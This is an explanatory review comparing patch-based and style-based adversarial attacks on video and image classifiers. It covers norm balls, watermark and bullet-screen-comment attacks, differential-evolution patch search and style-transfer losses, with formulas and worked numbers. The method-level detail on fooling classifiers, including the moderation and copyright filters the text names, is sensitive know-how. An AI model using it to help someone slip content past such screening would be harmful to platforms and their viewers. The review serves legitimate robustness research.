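# Unrestricted adversarial attacks that keep the meaning of a video or image: patches and style changes compared

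## What is an unrestricted attack, and what does it leave unchanged?

An unrestricted adversarial attack makes an image or video classifier give a wrong answer by changing the input heavily, often visibly, while people still recognise the same content. The idea grew out of research on changes too small for anyone to notice. Most such attacks on video either paste something over part of the picture or alter its colours and textures.

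### Classifiers, attackers and the norm ball

A video classifier is a program, in practice a neural network, that takes a short clip and returns a confidence score and one label from a fixed list, usually the name of an action such as archery or a haircut. Platforms want classifiers to screen uploads because people cannot watch everything. *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger that an uploader could alter a violent clip until the classifier passes it as harmless and the public sees it.

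The altered clip x′ is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model mislabels it while people still see the original content. The model under attack, f, is called the victim model. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one wrong label yₜ that the attacker chose, so it needs f(x′) = yₜ. An untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than the true label y₀, so it needs only f(x′) ≠ y₀. With 101 possible labels, 100 would count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one would for a targeted attack.

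Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's parameters and can compute which change to each pixel would most increase its error. In a black-box attack, they see only the model's outputs, so they submit a clip, read the result and try again. Each submission is called a query. Cao and colleagues let their attacker see only the top label and its score, and counted an attack as failed if it hadn't succeeded within 300,000 queries. They argue that some limit is necessary because an attacker with unlimited queries would always succeed eventually.

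Older research also required the altered input x′ to stay within a fixed distance ε of the original x, written ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The set of inputs within this distance is called a norm ball, and p indicates how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack that obeys such a limit, with ε small, is a restricted attack. An unrestricted attack has no small limit on the total change and has to preserve what people see in the input by some other means.

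### Why researchers left the norm ball

Small adversarial changes are hard to find without access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker cannot compute which direction of change lowers the correct label's score, so the usual method estimates it by submitting many copies of the clip with slight random noise and moving towards those that lower the score. Each step therefore takes a whole batch of queries. In a targeted attack, the common procedure starts from a clip that already has the wanted label and moves it towards the original, keeping that label throughout, until it lies inside the ball of allowed changes around the original. The smaller the ball, the further the clip has to move.

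Cao and colleagues ran three restricted attacks of this type, which need many queries, against a standard video classifier. Targeted attacks took an average of more than 117,000 queries with the most efficient method and more than 228,000 with the least efficient. These averages are lower bounds because 15 to 40 per cent of the clips reached the query limit without the attack succeeding.

Restricted attacks also proved fragile. The same team passed the altered clips through ComDefend, a defence that compresses and rebuilds a video, which tends to remove fine noise. This restored the correct label for 74 to 95 per cent of the clips. Adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples, also helps when the defender trains against the same norm that the attacker uses. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) gives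 many defences' reliance on the norm bound as a reason to drop it.

Attacks need many queries when they search for a change by trial and error, but a small change does not always require such a search. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps its change inside an ℓ∞ ball and sends the victim model no queries. It takes a pattern from another network's response to an unrelated clip, scales it down and adds it to every frame. This fooled two standard classifiers on 70 to 74 per cent of clips, though the attack did not choose which wrong label they gave. Researchers also still use norm-bounded attacks. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes one on video foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks.

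Another objection to the ball is that it is unrealistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who would care about staying within ε and found few. Their best-known example is a person who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with odd cropping or a large border as long as they can still watch the fight. Streamers do in fact crop the picture or re-film a television screen.

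### Two meanings of "unrestricted"

The word "unrestricted" originally had a broader meaning than it now has in work on video. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would build a model to tell birds from bicycles and attackers could send it any picture, including one they had drawn, photographed from a strange angle or found in an archive. There was no original picture, so there was no distance to measure. An attack succeeded if, for example, every human judge agreed that the picture plainly showed a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle". The model could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake broke the defence.

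Other researchers use "unrestricted" for a large change to a given original. Bhattad and colleagues recolour a photograph or give it the texture of another image. In one of their examples, a grey road turns blue and the car on it remains clearly visible, but the classifier labels the image "tench", a fish. A viewer can compare the altered picture with the original.

Gilmer and colleagues had already separated the two situations, under other names. A content-constrained input may be any picture of a cat. A content-preserving perturbation starts from a picture that the attacker did not choose, and the result must still show the same cat. Almost all attacks on video recognition are content-preserving, since the attacker has a clip that they want people to watch. The difference matters when reading success rates, because an attacker in Brown's contest can discard a picture that doesn't fool the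 model and pick another, while someone trying to get one particular clip past a filter cannot.

### What has to stay the same, and who decides

A change is semantic-invariant if it preserves the content that determines the correct label for a human viewer. For a clip labelled "haircut", that content is roughly a person, hair and the act of cutting. Turning the wall behind them green preserves this content, but a logo over the scissors might hide some of it.

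Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turned this into a definition. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of human annotators who give image x the label y. The altered image x′ preserves the meaning if the most common human label is the same for both:

arg max P_H(y | x) = arg max P_H(y | x′).

The attack succeeds if the model labels x correctly but gives x′ a different label. P_H can't be computed from pixels, so finding it requires asking people. According to the paper, without the norm bound there is no mathematical guarantee about appearance.

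Fazlija's definition adds a further condition, that people on average rate x′ as no more "modified" than genuine images, within a small tolerance. This condition is much stricter, and it doesn't fit how video researchers use the term. People may give a clip with a bright block in one corner the same label as before, even if it looks tampered with to everyone. Video researchers routinely call such attacks unrestricted, but the clip would fail Fazlija's definition. Experiments that measure whether an attack keeps the human label often give little evidence about whether people notice the change, and vice versa.

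Two recent experiments on still images illustrate the gap between keeping an image's subject recognisable and making the image look unmodified. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) describes attacks that change a secondary element of the picture, called the carrier. For each of 5,400 attacked images, three annotators chose the main subject from four options, one of which was the attacker's target label. Depending on the condition, between 99.74 and 99.93 per cent of the individual answers named the original subject. This is strong evidence that the label survived, but not that the images looked unmodified, which the annotators were not asked to judge. Fazlija and colleagues did put that question to 346 participants, who rated images from six attacks, and none of the six passed as unmodified.

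Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) show in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* that choosing a better formula for similarity only moves the human judgement to a different step. They point out that a penalty on squared ℓ2 distance amounts to assuming that acceptable variants of an image follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the original. Changes of the same size then count as equally bad, whether they add random speckle or show the same scene under a warmer lamp. Instead, they let the researcher list transformations that keep the meaning, such as scaling, rotating and mildly distorting a handwritten digit, and train a generative model on the results. They call this list subjective, and it has to be, because someone must decide how far a 6 can be rotated before it becomes a 9.

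### Patches, styles and changes that fit neither

*LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) roughly divides semantic-invariant attacks on video into two classes. A patch-based attack overlays part of the frame with a block cut from another video, a watermark, a logo, or the scrolling viewer comments that some video sites show over the picture. A style-based attack changes colour and texture but keeps shapes and actions, usually through style transfer, which keeps an image's content and gives it the colour and texture statistics of another image. A patch changes a small area drastically, while a style change alters nearly the whole frame more mildly. *LocalStyleFool* criticises patches as obtrusive and able to hide the action itself, and objects that restyling a whole frame can give people green skin.

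Some unrestricted attacks don't fit neatly into either patches or style changes. The same paper lists two such attacks on video, flicker and added frames. Flicker changes the colour of whole frames from moment to moment, without covering anything up or borrowing a texture. Added frames make the clip longer and leave every original pixel as it was. Geometric distortion doesn't fit well either, because it changes positions but keeps colours and objects. Brown and colleagues cite work in which small shifts and rotations of the picture were enough to cause errors, and Bhattad and colleagues mention an attack that bends an image by moving its pixels. The two categories cover most of the video work, but not everything an attacker could do.

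### What a norm measures: a worked example

Take a clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, which is the input size that Tang and colleagues use. It contains 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If n of them change by the same amount c, up or down, the ℓ2 size of the change is c√n. (The sums below assume that no value runs into the end of the scale.)

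| Change | Values altered | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, 8/255 on every value | 602,112 | 0.03 | about 24 |
| Patch on 5% of the values, each altered by 0.5 | about 30,100 | 0.5 | about 87 |
| Colour shift of 0.1 on every value | 602,112 | 0.1 | about 78 |

The noise is a typical restricted attack, with a change of eight steps on the usual 255-step scale for each colour. The patch and the colour shift both lie far outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 24. To fit inside it, the patch would have to shrink from about 25 by 25 pixels to 7 by 7 at the same strength, and the colour shift would have to drop to the level of the noise.

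The patch and the colour shift have similar ℓ2 sizes but look very different. The patch is a conspicuous square on an otherwise unchanged picture, while the colour shift lightly tints the whole picture. The patch is five times larger than the tint in the ℓ∞ norm, but it alters only a twentieth as many values. The three measures rank the two changes differently, and none was designed to match what a viewer would report.

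Whichever norm is used, changes of the same size can look very different. Raising every red value by 0.1 and lowering every blue value by 0.1 makes the clip look warmer. Choosing the sign of each of those changes at random fills the clip with coarse grain instead, yet the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes are exactly the same. Moving the patch from an empty corner onto the actor's hands changes no norm, but the viewer may no longer be able to tell what the actor is doing. Norms also don't measure how the changes are spread over time. The patch's 30,100 values could instead fill four-fifths of a single frame, which would appear as one brief flash rather than a steady square.

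For this reason, Cao and colleagues did not hold both attacks to a common norm when they compared their style-based attack with a patch-based one. Under a looser limit, the patch attack would have needed fewer queries but produced an even more obvious patch, and the size of a style change depends on which style image the attacker picks. Their reasoning is sound, but when the two classes are compared without a shared limit, one attack may need fewer queries simply because it changes the picture more crudely.

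### The clips and the models

Most published results use a few public datasets. UCF-101 contains 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 action classes. HMDB-51 has 6,849 clips in 51 classes, drawn from films and web videos. Kinetics is far larger and comes in several editions, including Kinetics-400, with 400 classes, and Kinetics-700, with about 650,000 clips in 700 classes. More than 40 per cent of the Kinetics-700 clips have a resolution of at least 1280 by 720, which is over seventy times as many pixels per frame as in the example above. Researchers usually shrink a clip to the model's input size before they attack it, which leaves little room for fine detail.

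The video classifiers usually attacked are C3D and I3D. C3D processes 16 frames at once with filters that span height, width and time. I3D extends the filters of an image classifier along the time axis and also uses optical flow, an estimate of where each pixel moves between two frames. For Kinetics-700, Cao and colleagues replaced C3D with R3D, a deeper network that also uses three-dimensional filters. On unaltered test clips, their C3D was right 85.2 per cent of the time on UCF-101 but only 67.0 per cent on HMDB-51, and their I3D was right 86.9 and 62.8 per cent of the time. On Kinetics-700, I3D reached 68.4 per cent and R3D 63.1. A model that already mislabels a third of its clips is not hard to fool, so a fair test counts only the clips it got right before the attack.

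C3D and I3D date from 2015 and 2017, but Tang and colleagues still call them the de facto baselines for robustness tests. This makes some sense, because results from different years stay comparable. It is less certain how well those results apply to current systems. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which studies models that send each input through only some of their sub-networks, reports that video recognition remains vulnerable and that research on defences for it is still limited. The fooling rates for StyleFool and FeatureFool also call for caution, because the experiments used 100 clips from each dataset, so a single clip changes a rate by one percentage point.

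## How does a patch-based attack choose what to paste and where?

A patch has a texture, a shape, a position and a degree of transparency, and on video it also has a set of frames in which it appears. Each property left open multiplies the number of combinations to try, and a black-box attacker needs a query to test each one. Published methods therefore fix most of the properties in advance and search over the rest. Researchers developed these searches on still images before applying them to video.

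### Patches on still images

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised the texture and left the position to chance, because they wanted a sticker that would work anywhere in any scene. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image x after someone pastes the patch p at location l with a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The trained patch is

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))],

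where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. In each training step, a program pastes the current patch into random photographs, computes how each of its pixels affects the probability of ŷ, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. This calculation needs a classifier's gradients, so training is white-box. Using the finished patch takes no queries, and the attacker needn't know what else will be in the picture.

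In a demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When a printed sticker was placed on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. The paper explains that pictures often contain several objects but training allows only one label, so a classifier learns to find the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than anything real. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way, worked much less well. To fool an unfamiliar classifier reliably, a universal patch has to be far larger than a change designed for one image.

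*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to black-box attacks. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded choices. In the simplest version, the agent chose the corners and colours of three plain rectangles. This worked for untargeted attacks but usually failed for targeted ones. Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, only 26 per cent of images got the target label, although the rectangles covered 18 per cent of the picture. According to Yang and colleagues, a plain patch removes information that supports the true label but adds none that supports another.

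They therefore built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They passed training images through a neural network and computed Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of the network's features occurs together, regardless of where in the picture. They grouped similar matrices and generated a texture image from the centre of each group. For each patch, the agent chose a texture from the target label's entry, a region of it to cut out, and a place to paste that region. It added patches of a fixed size one at a time until the label changed or it reached the maximum number of patches.

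| Size of each patch (share of image) | Images given the target label | Total occluded area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| 4% | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| 10% | 100% | 15.4% | 3,747 |

These are the targeted results against ResNet-50 on 1,000 images. Larger patches needed fewer queries but covered more of the image. In untargeted attacks, patches that each took up 2 per cent of the image cut the classifier's accuracy from 72.8 to 0.3 per cent. These attacks needed an average of 983 queries and covered 3.1 per cent of the image in total, while the coloured rectangles needed 9,681 queries and covered 5.4 per cent.

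A watermark leaves much less to choose. Jia and Cao (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, took an existing logo or piece of text and searched only for its position (p, q) and its opacity α. Each pixel under the watermark becomes

(α × watermark + (255 − α) × image) / 255,

so the watermark is invisible at α = 0 and solid at α = 255. The search looks for the three numbers that give the true label the lowest score. It builds on basin hopping, which moves to the best nearby solution, jumps a random distance, improves the solution again and keeps it if the score has fallen. Because this often got stuck, Jia and Cao ran it on several solutions at once and mixed values from each old solution with values from its improved version.

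The attack's success depended heavily on the watermark's size. University logos fooled five ImageNet classifiers on an average of 97 per cent of images at 4/9 of the picture's size, but on 69 per cent at 1/16. The largest watermarks were easy to notice, even though they were partly transparent.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, gave up any recognisable content. Their method limits how many pixels may change but lets those pixels take any colour. It starts from a random set of pixels and tries to reduce the margin

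L = f_y − max f_r, taken over all labels r other than y,

where f_y is the score of the true label y. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. At each step, the program swaps some of the chosen pixels for others, gives the newcomers random extreme colours, and keeps the result only if L falls. The swaps get smaller as the search goes on.

With 150 pixels, about 0.3 per cent of the image, the random search fooled a standard classifier every time, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels, it raised the same classifier's error rate to 98.2 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent for the best white-box method in that test. Gradients show how to adjust a colour slightly, but they are a poor guide to which pixels to change. Croce and colleagues applied the same framework to square patches and report very high untargeted success with 20 by 20 pixel squares in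 224 by 224 pixel images.

### Comments as patches

*Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that imitates bullet-screen comments, the viewer comments that scroll across a video. An image-captioning network writes the comment text by describing the first frame. Each comment moves one pixel to the left per frame. The attack fixes the font, colour and number of comments in advance, so the search only has to find where each comment starts and how opaque it is.

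The agent is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence and keeps a running summary of it. For each comment i, it chooses three actions: the horizontal position uᵢ, the vertical position vᵢ and the opacity αᵢ, which ranges from about half to fully solid. With four comments, there are 12 actions. The state is the LSTM's summary of the actions so far. At each step, the network turns this summary into a probability for every possible value of the next action, draws a value according to those probabilities and feeds it back in as the next input. The agent can learn about the clip only through the reward, because the clip is not one of its inputs.

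After the last action, the program draws the comments onto the clip, queries the victim model and computes the reward

r = log(1 − p_y) − λ × IoU,

where p_y is the model's score for the true label. The logarithm is close to zero when p_y is small and strongly negative when the model is confident of the true label. IoU is the area that comments share divided by the total area they cover, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. An attack counts as successful only if the label is wrong and no comments overlap. If several versions qualify in the same batch, the program picks the one that hides least of the salient region, the part of the picture likely to draw the eye.

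The agent improves through a rule called REINFORCE. It draws a batch of B complete action sequences, and then moves its parameters θ in the direction

(1/B) Σ rₙ ∇ log Pₙ,

where Pₙ is the probability that the agent gave to the nth sequence and rₙ is that sequence's reward. Moving along ∇ log Pₙ makes a sequence more likely. Multiplying by the reward makes the size and direction of the move depend on how well the sequence did.

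### One policy update in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has one comment and only has to decide whether to put it in the top, middle or bottom row. The agent has a score θ for each row, all starting at 0, so each row has a probability of one third. It tries each row once.

| Row | True-label score p_y | Reward log(1 − p_y) | Change in θ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
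| Top | 0.9 | −2.30 | −0.26 | 25% |
| Middle | 0.5 | −0.69 | +0.28 | 43% |
| Bottom | 0.8 | −1.61 | −0.02 | 32% |

With equal starting probabilities, one draw per row and a step size of 1, the rule changes each score by a third of the difference between its reward and the average reward of −1.54. The middle row's score therefore rises by (−0.69 + 1.54)/3 = 0.28. The new probabilities are proportional to e raised to the new scores.

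All three rewards are negative, but the middle row becomes more likely because its reward is above average. The update took three queries and made the best row only moderately more likely. The real agent has to learn 12 such decisions at once, each with many more options, so even a successful attack can take thousands of queries.

### What the comment attack achieved

Chen and colleagues tested two clips per action class that the victim model had labelled correctly. Besides C3D, they attacked LRCN, which analyses frames separately and combines the results in order, and I3D-Slow, which works at a low frame rate. For comparison with the agent, they also placed comments at random, allowing as many tries as the agent had made queries.

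| Dataset and model | Accuracy before attack | Fooling rate with agent | Fooling rate with random placement | Occluded area with agent | Average queries with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 85.9% | 90.1% | 68.8% | 7.5% | 4,273 |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 64.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 5.5% | 1,673 (doubtful) |
| UCF-101, I3D-Slow | 63.4% | 96.5% | 89.6% | 5.8% | 1,673 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 60.0% | 91.2% | 83.3% | 6.4% | 3,122 |
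| HMDB-51, LRCN | 37.4% | 99.0% | 93.9% | 4.8% | 980 |
| HMDB-51, I3D-Slow | 34.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 4.8% | 949 |

The doubtful query count is probably a misprint, because it repeats the I3D-Slow value and contradicts the paper's statement that, on LRCN, the agent needed at least 22 per cent fewer queries than basin hopping.

Random placement did surprisingly well. In five of the six tests, the agent's fooling rate was only 1 to 8 percentage points higher. The gap was large, at 21 points, only against C3D on UCF-101, the most accurate model in the table. Much of the attack's success therefore came from putting comments in the picture and trying many placements, rather than from a learned strategy. Several of the attacked models were also weak. LRCN and I3D-Slow mislabelled more than 60 per cent of HMDB-51 clips before any attack.

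Adding more comments did not always raise the fooling rate. In a separate test on C3D, it rose from 68 per cent with two comments to 79 per cent with four, but fell to 73 per cent with six. Six comments hide more of the frame but are harder to arrange without overlap, and any overlap counts as a failure.

### Searching with only the top label

The comment attack needs the model's score because its reward depends on small changes in p_y. If a system returns only a label, the attacker can't measure progress until the label changes. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE), which starts from clips that already fool the model, much as targeted restricted attacks do, and then shrinks the patches.

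The texture comes from a second video that the model assigns to another class. In a targeted attack, this is the target class. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to a texture dictionary because a black-box attacker rarely has the victim's training data. If M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere, the altered clip is

x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × x_tar,

where x is the original clip and x_tar is the second video. Each patch is a rectangular window through which part of the second video shows. The search decides only where the corners of the windows are and which frames, called keyframes, have one.

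The program starts by drawing random rectangles and random sets of keyframes, and queries the model with each candidate. It keeps only those that already produce the wanted error, and stops once it has a small population of them.

**Fitness.** Each candidate gets a value g, and lower is better:

g = ‖x − x′‖₀ − λ × Iₜ if the attack succeeds, and g = ∞ if it fails.

The ℓ0 norm ‖x − x′‖₀ counts how many values have changed, so it measures patch area. Iₜ is the area shared by patches in different keyframes, and subtracting it favours patches that stay in roughly the same place. The attacker can calculate both terms without querying the model. The query only determines whether g is finite, but the search still has a smoothly varying quantity to reduce.

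**Mutation.** The program takes the best candidate and two others, i and j, chosen at random. It combines their corner positions P and keyframe lists K:

P_new = P_best + γ(P_i − P_j)

K_new = K_best AND (K_i OR K_j).

The first line moves the best rectangle by a multiple γ of the difference between the other two, so the moves get smaller as the candidates become more alike. The second line keeps a keyframe only if the best candidate and at least one of the others have it, so mutation can remove keyframes but cannot add any.

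**Crossover** here randomly shifts the corners slightly and switches a few frames on or off, rather than exchanging values between parents as in many evolutionary methods. This can restore a keyframe that mutation has removed. Without crossover, the search settled too early, and the occluded area in targeted attacks rose by 20 per cent.

In the selection step, the new candidate replaces the worst member of the population if its g is lower than that member's. Otherwise, the program discards the new candidate. The cycle continues until g is small enough or the queries run out.

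Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best candidate has a 400-pixel patch in each of frames 1, 3, 4 and 7, with its left edge at pixel 40. A second candidate has patches in frames 1 and 4 with a left edge at 52, and a third has patches in frames 2, 4 and 7 with a left edge at 49. With γ = 1, the new left edge is 40 + (52 − 49) = 43. The new candidate keeps the best candidate's patches only in frames that at least one of the other two also uses, so frame 3 loses its patch. If the patch keeps its size, the total area drops from 1,600 to 1,200 pixels. One query then shows whether the model still gives the wanted label. If it doesn't, g is infinite regardless of the area.

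Jiang and colleagues tested STDE against three models on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. The fooling rate was 100 per cent in every targeted and untargeted test. Untargeted attacks covered 0.7 to 6.1 per cent of the video and took about 1,800 to 2,800 queries on average. Targeted attacks covered 7.0 to 26.1 per cent and took about 2,700 to 8,300 queries on average.

The search keeps only candidates that already fool the model, so the perfect fooling rate is less impressive than it sounds. If the windows are large enough, most of the model's input comes from the second video, and the target label is hardly a mistake. The occluded area is more informative, but it is averaged over the whole video, including frames without any patch, so the share hidden within a patched frame can be considerably higher. The results at the low end are still striking, because one model changed its label when less than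 1 per cent of the video had changed.

The choice of frames was especially useful in targeted attacks. When Jiang and colleagues switched off that part of the search, the area covered in one targeted test on Kinetics-400 rose from 7.0 to 18.4 per cent. The source of the second video mattered less, as ten clips from YouTube worked about as well as clips from the dataset.

### Why use a comment or a watermark?

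Plain blocks and coloured dots show that someone has tampered with a picture. A "meaningful" patch is one that viewers have an ordinary explanation for. Jia and Cao argue that a watermark neither stops people from understanding an image nor makes them suspicious, and can still protect the owner's copyright. Chen and colleagues make the same case for comments, which are familiar to regular users of some video sites. Brown and colleagues had already disguised their patch as a tie-dye peace sign, and suggested that people who noticed it might take it for art.

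Comments are also thin and scattered, so a small total area can reach several parts of the frame. Chen and colleagues say this is why comments usually fooled the models more often than a white square did.

The claim that the comments don't arouse suspicion has weaker support. Chen and colleagues tested it with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look, and found that the comments stood out less than a white square. This does not show that viewers would accept the comments as genuine. Scrolling comments also look normal only on sites that have them.

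To be convincing, a disguised patch needs a plausible position as well as a plausible appearance. In tests on photographs of faces, Jia and Cao allowed watermarks only to the left or right of the face. Small logos and lines of text still fooled a face-recognition model on 50 to 63 per cent of the images. The team also confined television-station logos to the top right corner, where viewers expect them.

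### What the search cannot reach

The attacks differ in how they search, but also in what they allow the search to change.

| Attack | Feedback | Fixed in advance | Open to the search | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Gradients | Target label | Texture | Gradient descent |
| Yang and colleagues, textured version | Scores | Texture dictionary, patch size | Choice of texture, position | Reinforcement learning |
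| Jia and Cao | Scores | Logo or text, size | Position, opacity | Basin hopping with evolution |
| Croce and colleagues, pixel version | Scores | Number of pixels | Which pixels, their colours | Random search |
| Chen and colleagues | Scores | Text, font, colour, number | Position, opacity | Reinforcement learning |
| Jiang and colleagues | Top label | Texture from a second video | Rectangle corners, keyframes | Differential evolution |

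The comment attack is untargeted. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LogoStyleFool*, say that a targeted version performs far worse, and blame the limited search space of reinforcement learning. The limit must be in the variety of options, because there are a great many of them. On a frame of 112 by 112 pixels, a comment 60 pixels wide and 9 high has about 2.3 million combinations of position and opacity, and four comments have roughly 3 × 10²⁵, but they all show the same text in the same colour. Moving white letters around can hide evidence of surfing, but it is unlikely to add anything that resembles billiards.

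The main problem seems to be what the agent is allowed to paste, rather than reinforcement learning itself. PatchAttack's agent gave nearly all images the target label once it had suitable textures. When Jiang and colleagues adapted that attack to video, with texture from a target clip and only the top label as feedback, it still succeeded on 52 to 83 per cent of clips. They also used STDE's search to place comment-shaped patches, but the comments still mostly failed. White comments reached the target label on only 17.8 per cent of clips and comments filled with the target video on 23.8 per cent, whereas rectangles had succeeded every time. Comments are thin strips, which probably show too little of the target video at once.

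A published figure that appears to support the case against reinforcement learning is probably wrong. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, put PatchAttack's targeted fooling rate on ImageNet at about 10 per cent. PatchAttack's own results for its textured version are between 97 and 100 per cent. Its summary gives 10 per cent as the average area covered in targeted attacks, so the two figures may have been confused.

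Both logo papers keep the agent and add a second search after it. The agent chooses a logo and its style, size and position, and the second search then alters the pixels inside the logo until the label changes. This gives the attack many more possible textures without requiring the agent to choose every pixel. The extra freedom doesn't necessarily increase the total number of queries. PatchAttack needed about a tenth as many queries with textures as with plain colours, because its dictionary had already narrowed the choice to patterns likely to work.

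## How does a style-based attack change a video's look and its label?

A style-based attack alters nearly the whole frame, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a position or size. The attacker has to pick an image to take the style from, re-render the clip in that style while preserving its shapes and actions, and make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers developed most of these steps on photographs before trying them on video.

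### Content and style as numbers

Style transfer compares images using a neural network already trained to classify photographs, usually VGG-19. Each layer of the network turns the image into a stack of grids called channels, which together make up the layer's feature map, F. One channel might have high values wherever the image contains vertical edges, and another wherever it contains something green.

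A program then adjusts the pixels of the new image x′ to reduce two quantities at once. In StyleFool, Cao and colleagues define them as

L_content = Σₖ ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖² / (HₖWₖCₖ)

L_style = Σₖ ‖Gₖ(s) − Gₖ(x′)‖² / Cₖ².

Here x is the original frame, s is the style image, and the sums run over layers k, each with height H, width W and C channels. The content loss compares two feature maps position by position. The style loss compares their Gram matrices, the same records of which features occur together that PatchAttack used. The entry for channels a and b is

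G_ab = Σₚ F_a(p) F_b(p),

which multiplies the two channels' values at each position p and adds up the results.

In this example, a single layer has two channels, A for vertical edges and B for green, and four positions. The table compares an original map with two rearrangements of it.

| Version | Channel A | Channel B | G_AA, G_AB, G_BB | Style loss | Content loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
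| Both channels swap positions 1 and 2 | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Only channel B is rearranged | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 5, 1, 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the original, the Gram matrix entry G_AB is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 4. When both channels swap the same positions, a green edge moves but stays green, so the Gram matrix doesn't change and only the content loss rises. When the green moves away from the edges, G_AB drops to 1 and the style loss rises to 4.5, although the content loss is smaller than in the first case. Reducing both losses together therefore tends to keep objects in place and change their appearance. Most methods also add a smoothness loss, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, to discourage speckle.

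### Colour and texture attacks on photographs

Bhattad and colleagues built one attack that changes colour and another that changes texture. The colour attack turns a photograph grey and gives it to a network trained to colour grey photographs using hints, which are small spots of colour at chosen points. One version of the attack changes the network itself. Its results were unrealistic, and they included the blue road that a classifier took for a tench. The other version adjusts only the hints and their positions. The network still colours as it learned to, so the picture looks more natural.

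Some objects have only one plausible colour. To preserve it, the team grouped the areas of a picture by colour, measured how uncertain the colouring network was about each group, and took the starting hints from the groups with the least uncertainty. A road then tends to stay grey, while an umbrella can change colour.

The texture attack moves a photograph's Gram matrices towards those of another image and adds a small penalty for any label other than the target. It has no content loss and relies on stopping after a few steps, before the photograph starts to look like a painting. Both attacks are white-box. They made three classifiers give the target label to 98 to 100 per cent of images. When Bhattad and colleagues tested the images on a classifier that the attack had not used, the success rate fell to 18 to 35 per cent, compared with 5 to 17 per cent for three earlier attacks.

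*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) uses a simpler description of style. It treats the mean and variance of each channel as the style and the pattern within the channel as the content. The attack changes the means and variances, and a second network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into a picture. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, write the change to a feature map φ as

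φ̃ = a(φ − μ) + bμ,

where μ is the channel's mean, and a and b are the factors that the attack chooses. Suppose that a channel has a mean of 4 and values of 3 and 5 at two positions. With a = 1.5 and b = 1.2, the values become 3.3 and 6.3. The higher value is still the higher one, so the pattern survives while the channel as a whole becomes stronger and more contrasting. Both factors must lie between 1/ε and ε, which means that the attack has a limit, but on the features rather than on the pixels.

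Liu and colleagues also let the size of the change vary between images. They build the attack on some classifiers, test it on others, and raise the size limit in steps until the test classifiers' confidence in the true label drops. Their team beat more than 1,500 others in a 2021 contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet. The winning version of their method keeps the change inside an ℓ∞ ball, so small changes could win even a contest for unrestricted attacks.

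### Restyling one region

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, restyle only a region that the attacker marks out. Their method, AdvCam, minimises

L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λL_adv,

where L_adv is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and a larger λ favours a wrong label over a natural look. After each step, the program restores every pixel outside the region. The style can be rust on a traffic sign or a logo on a shirt.

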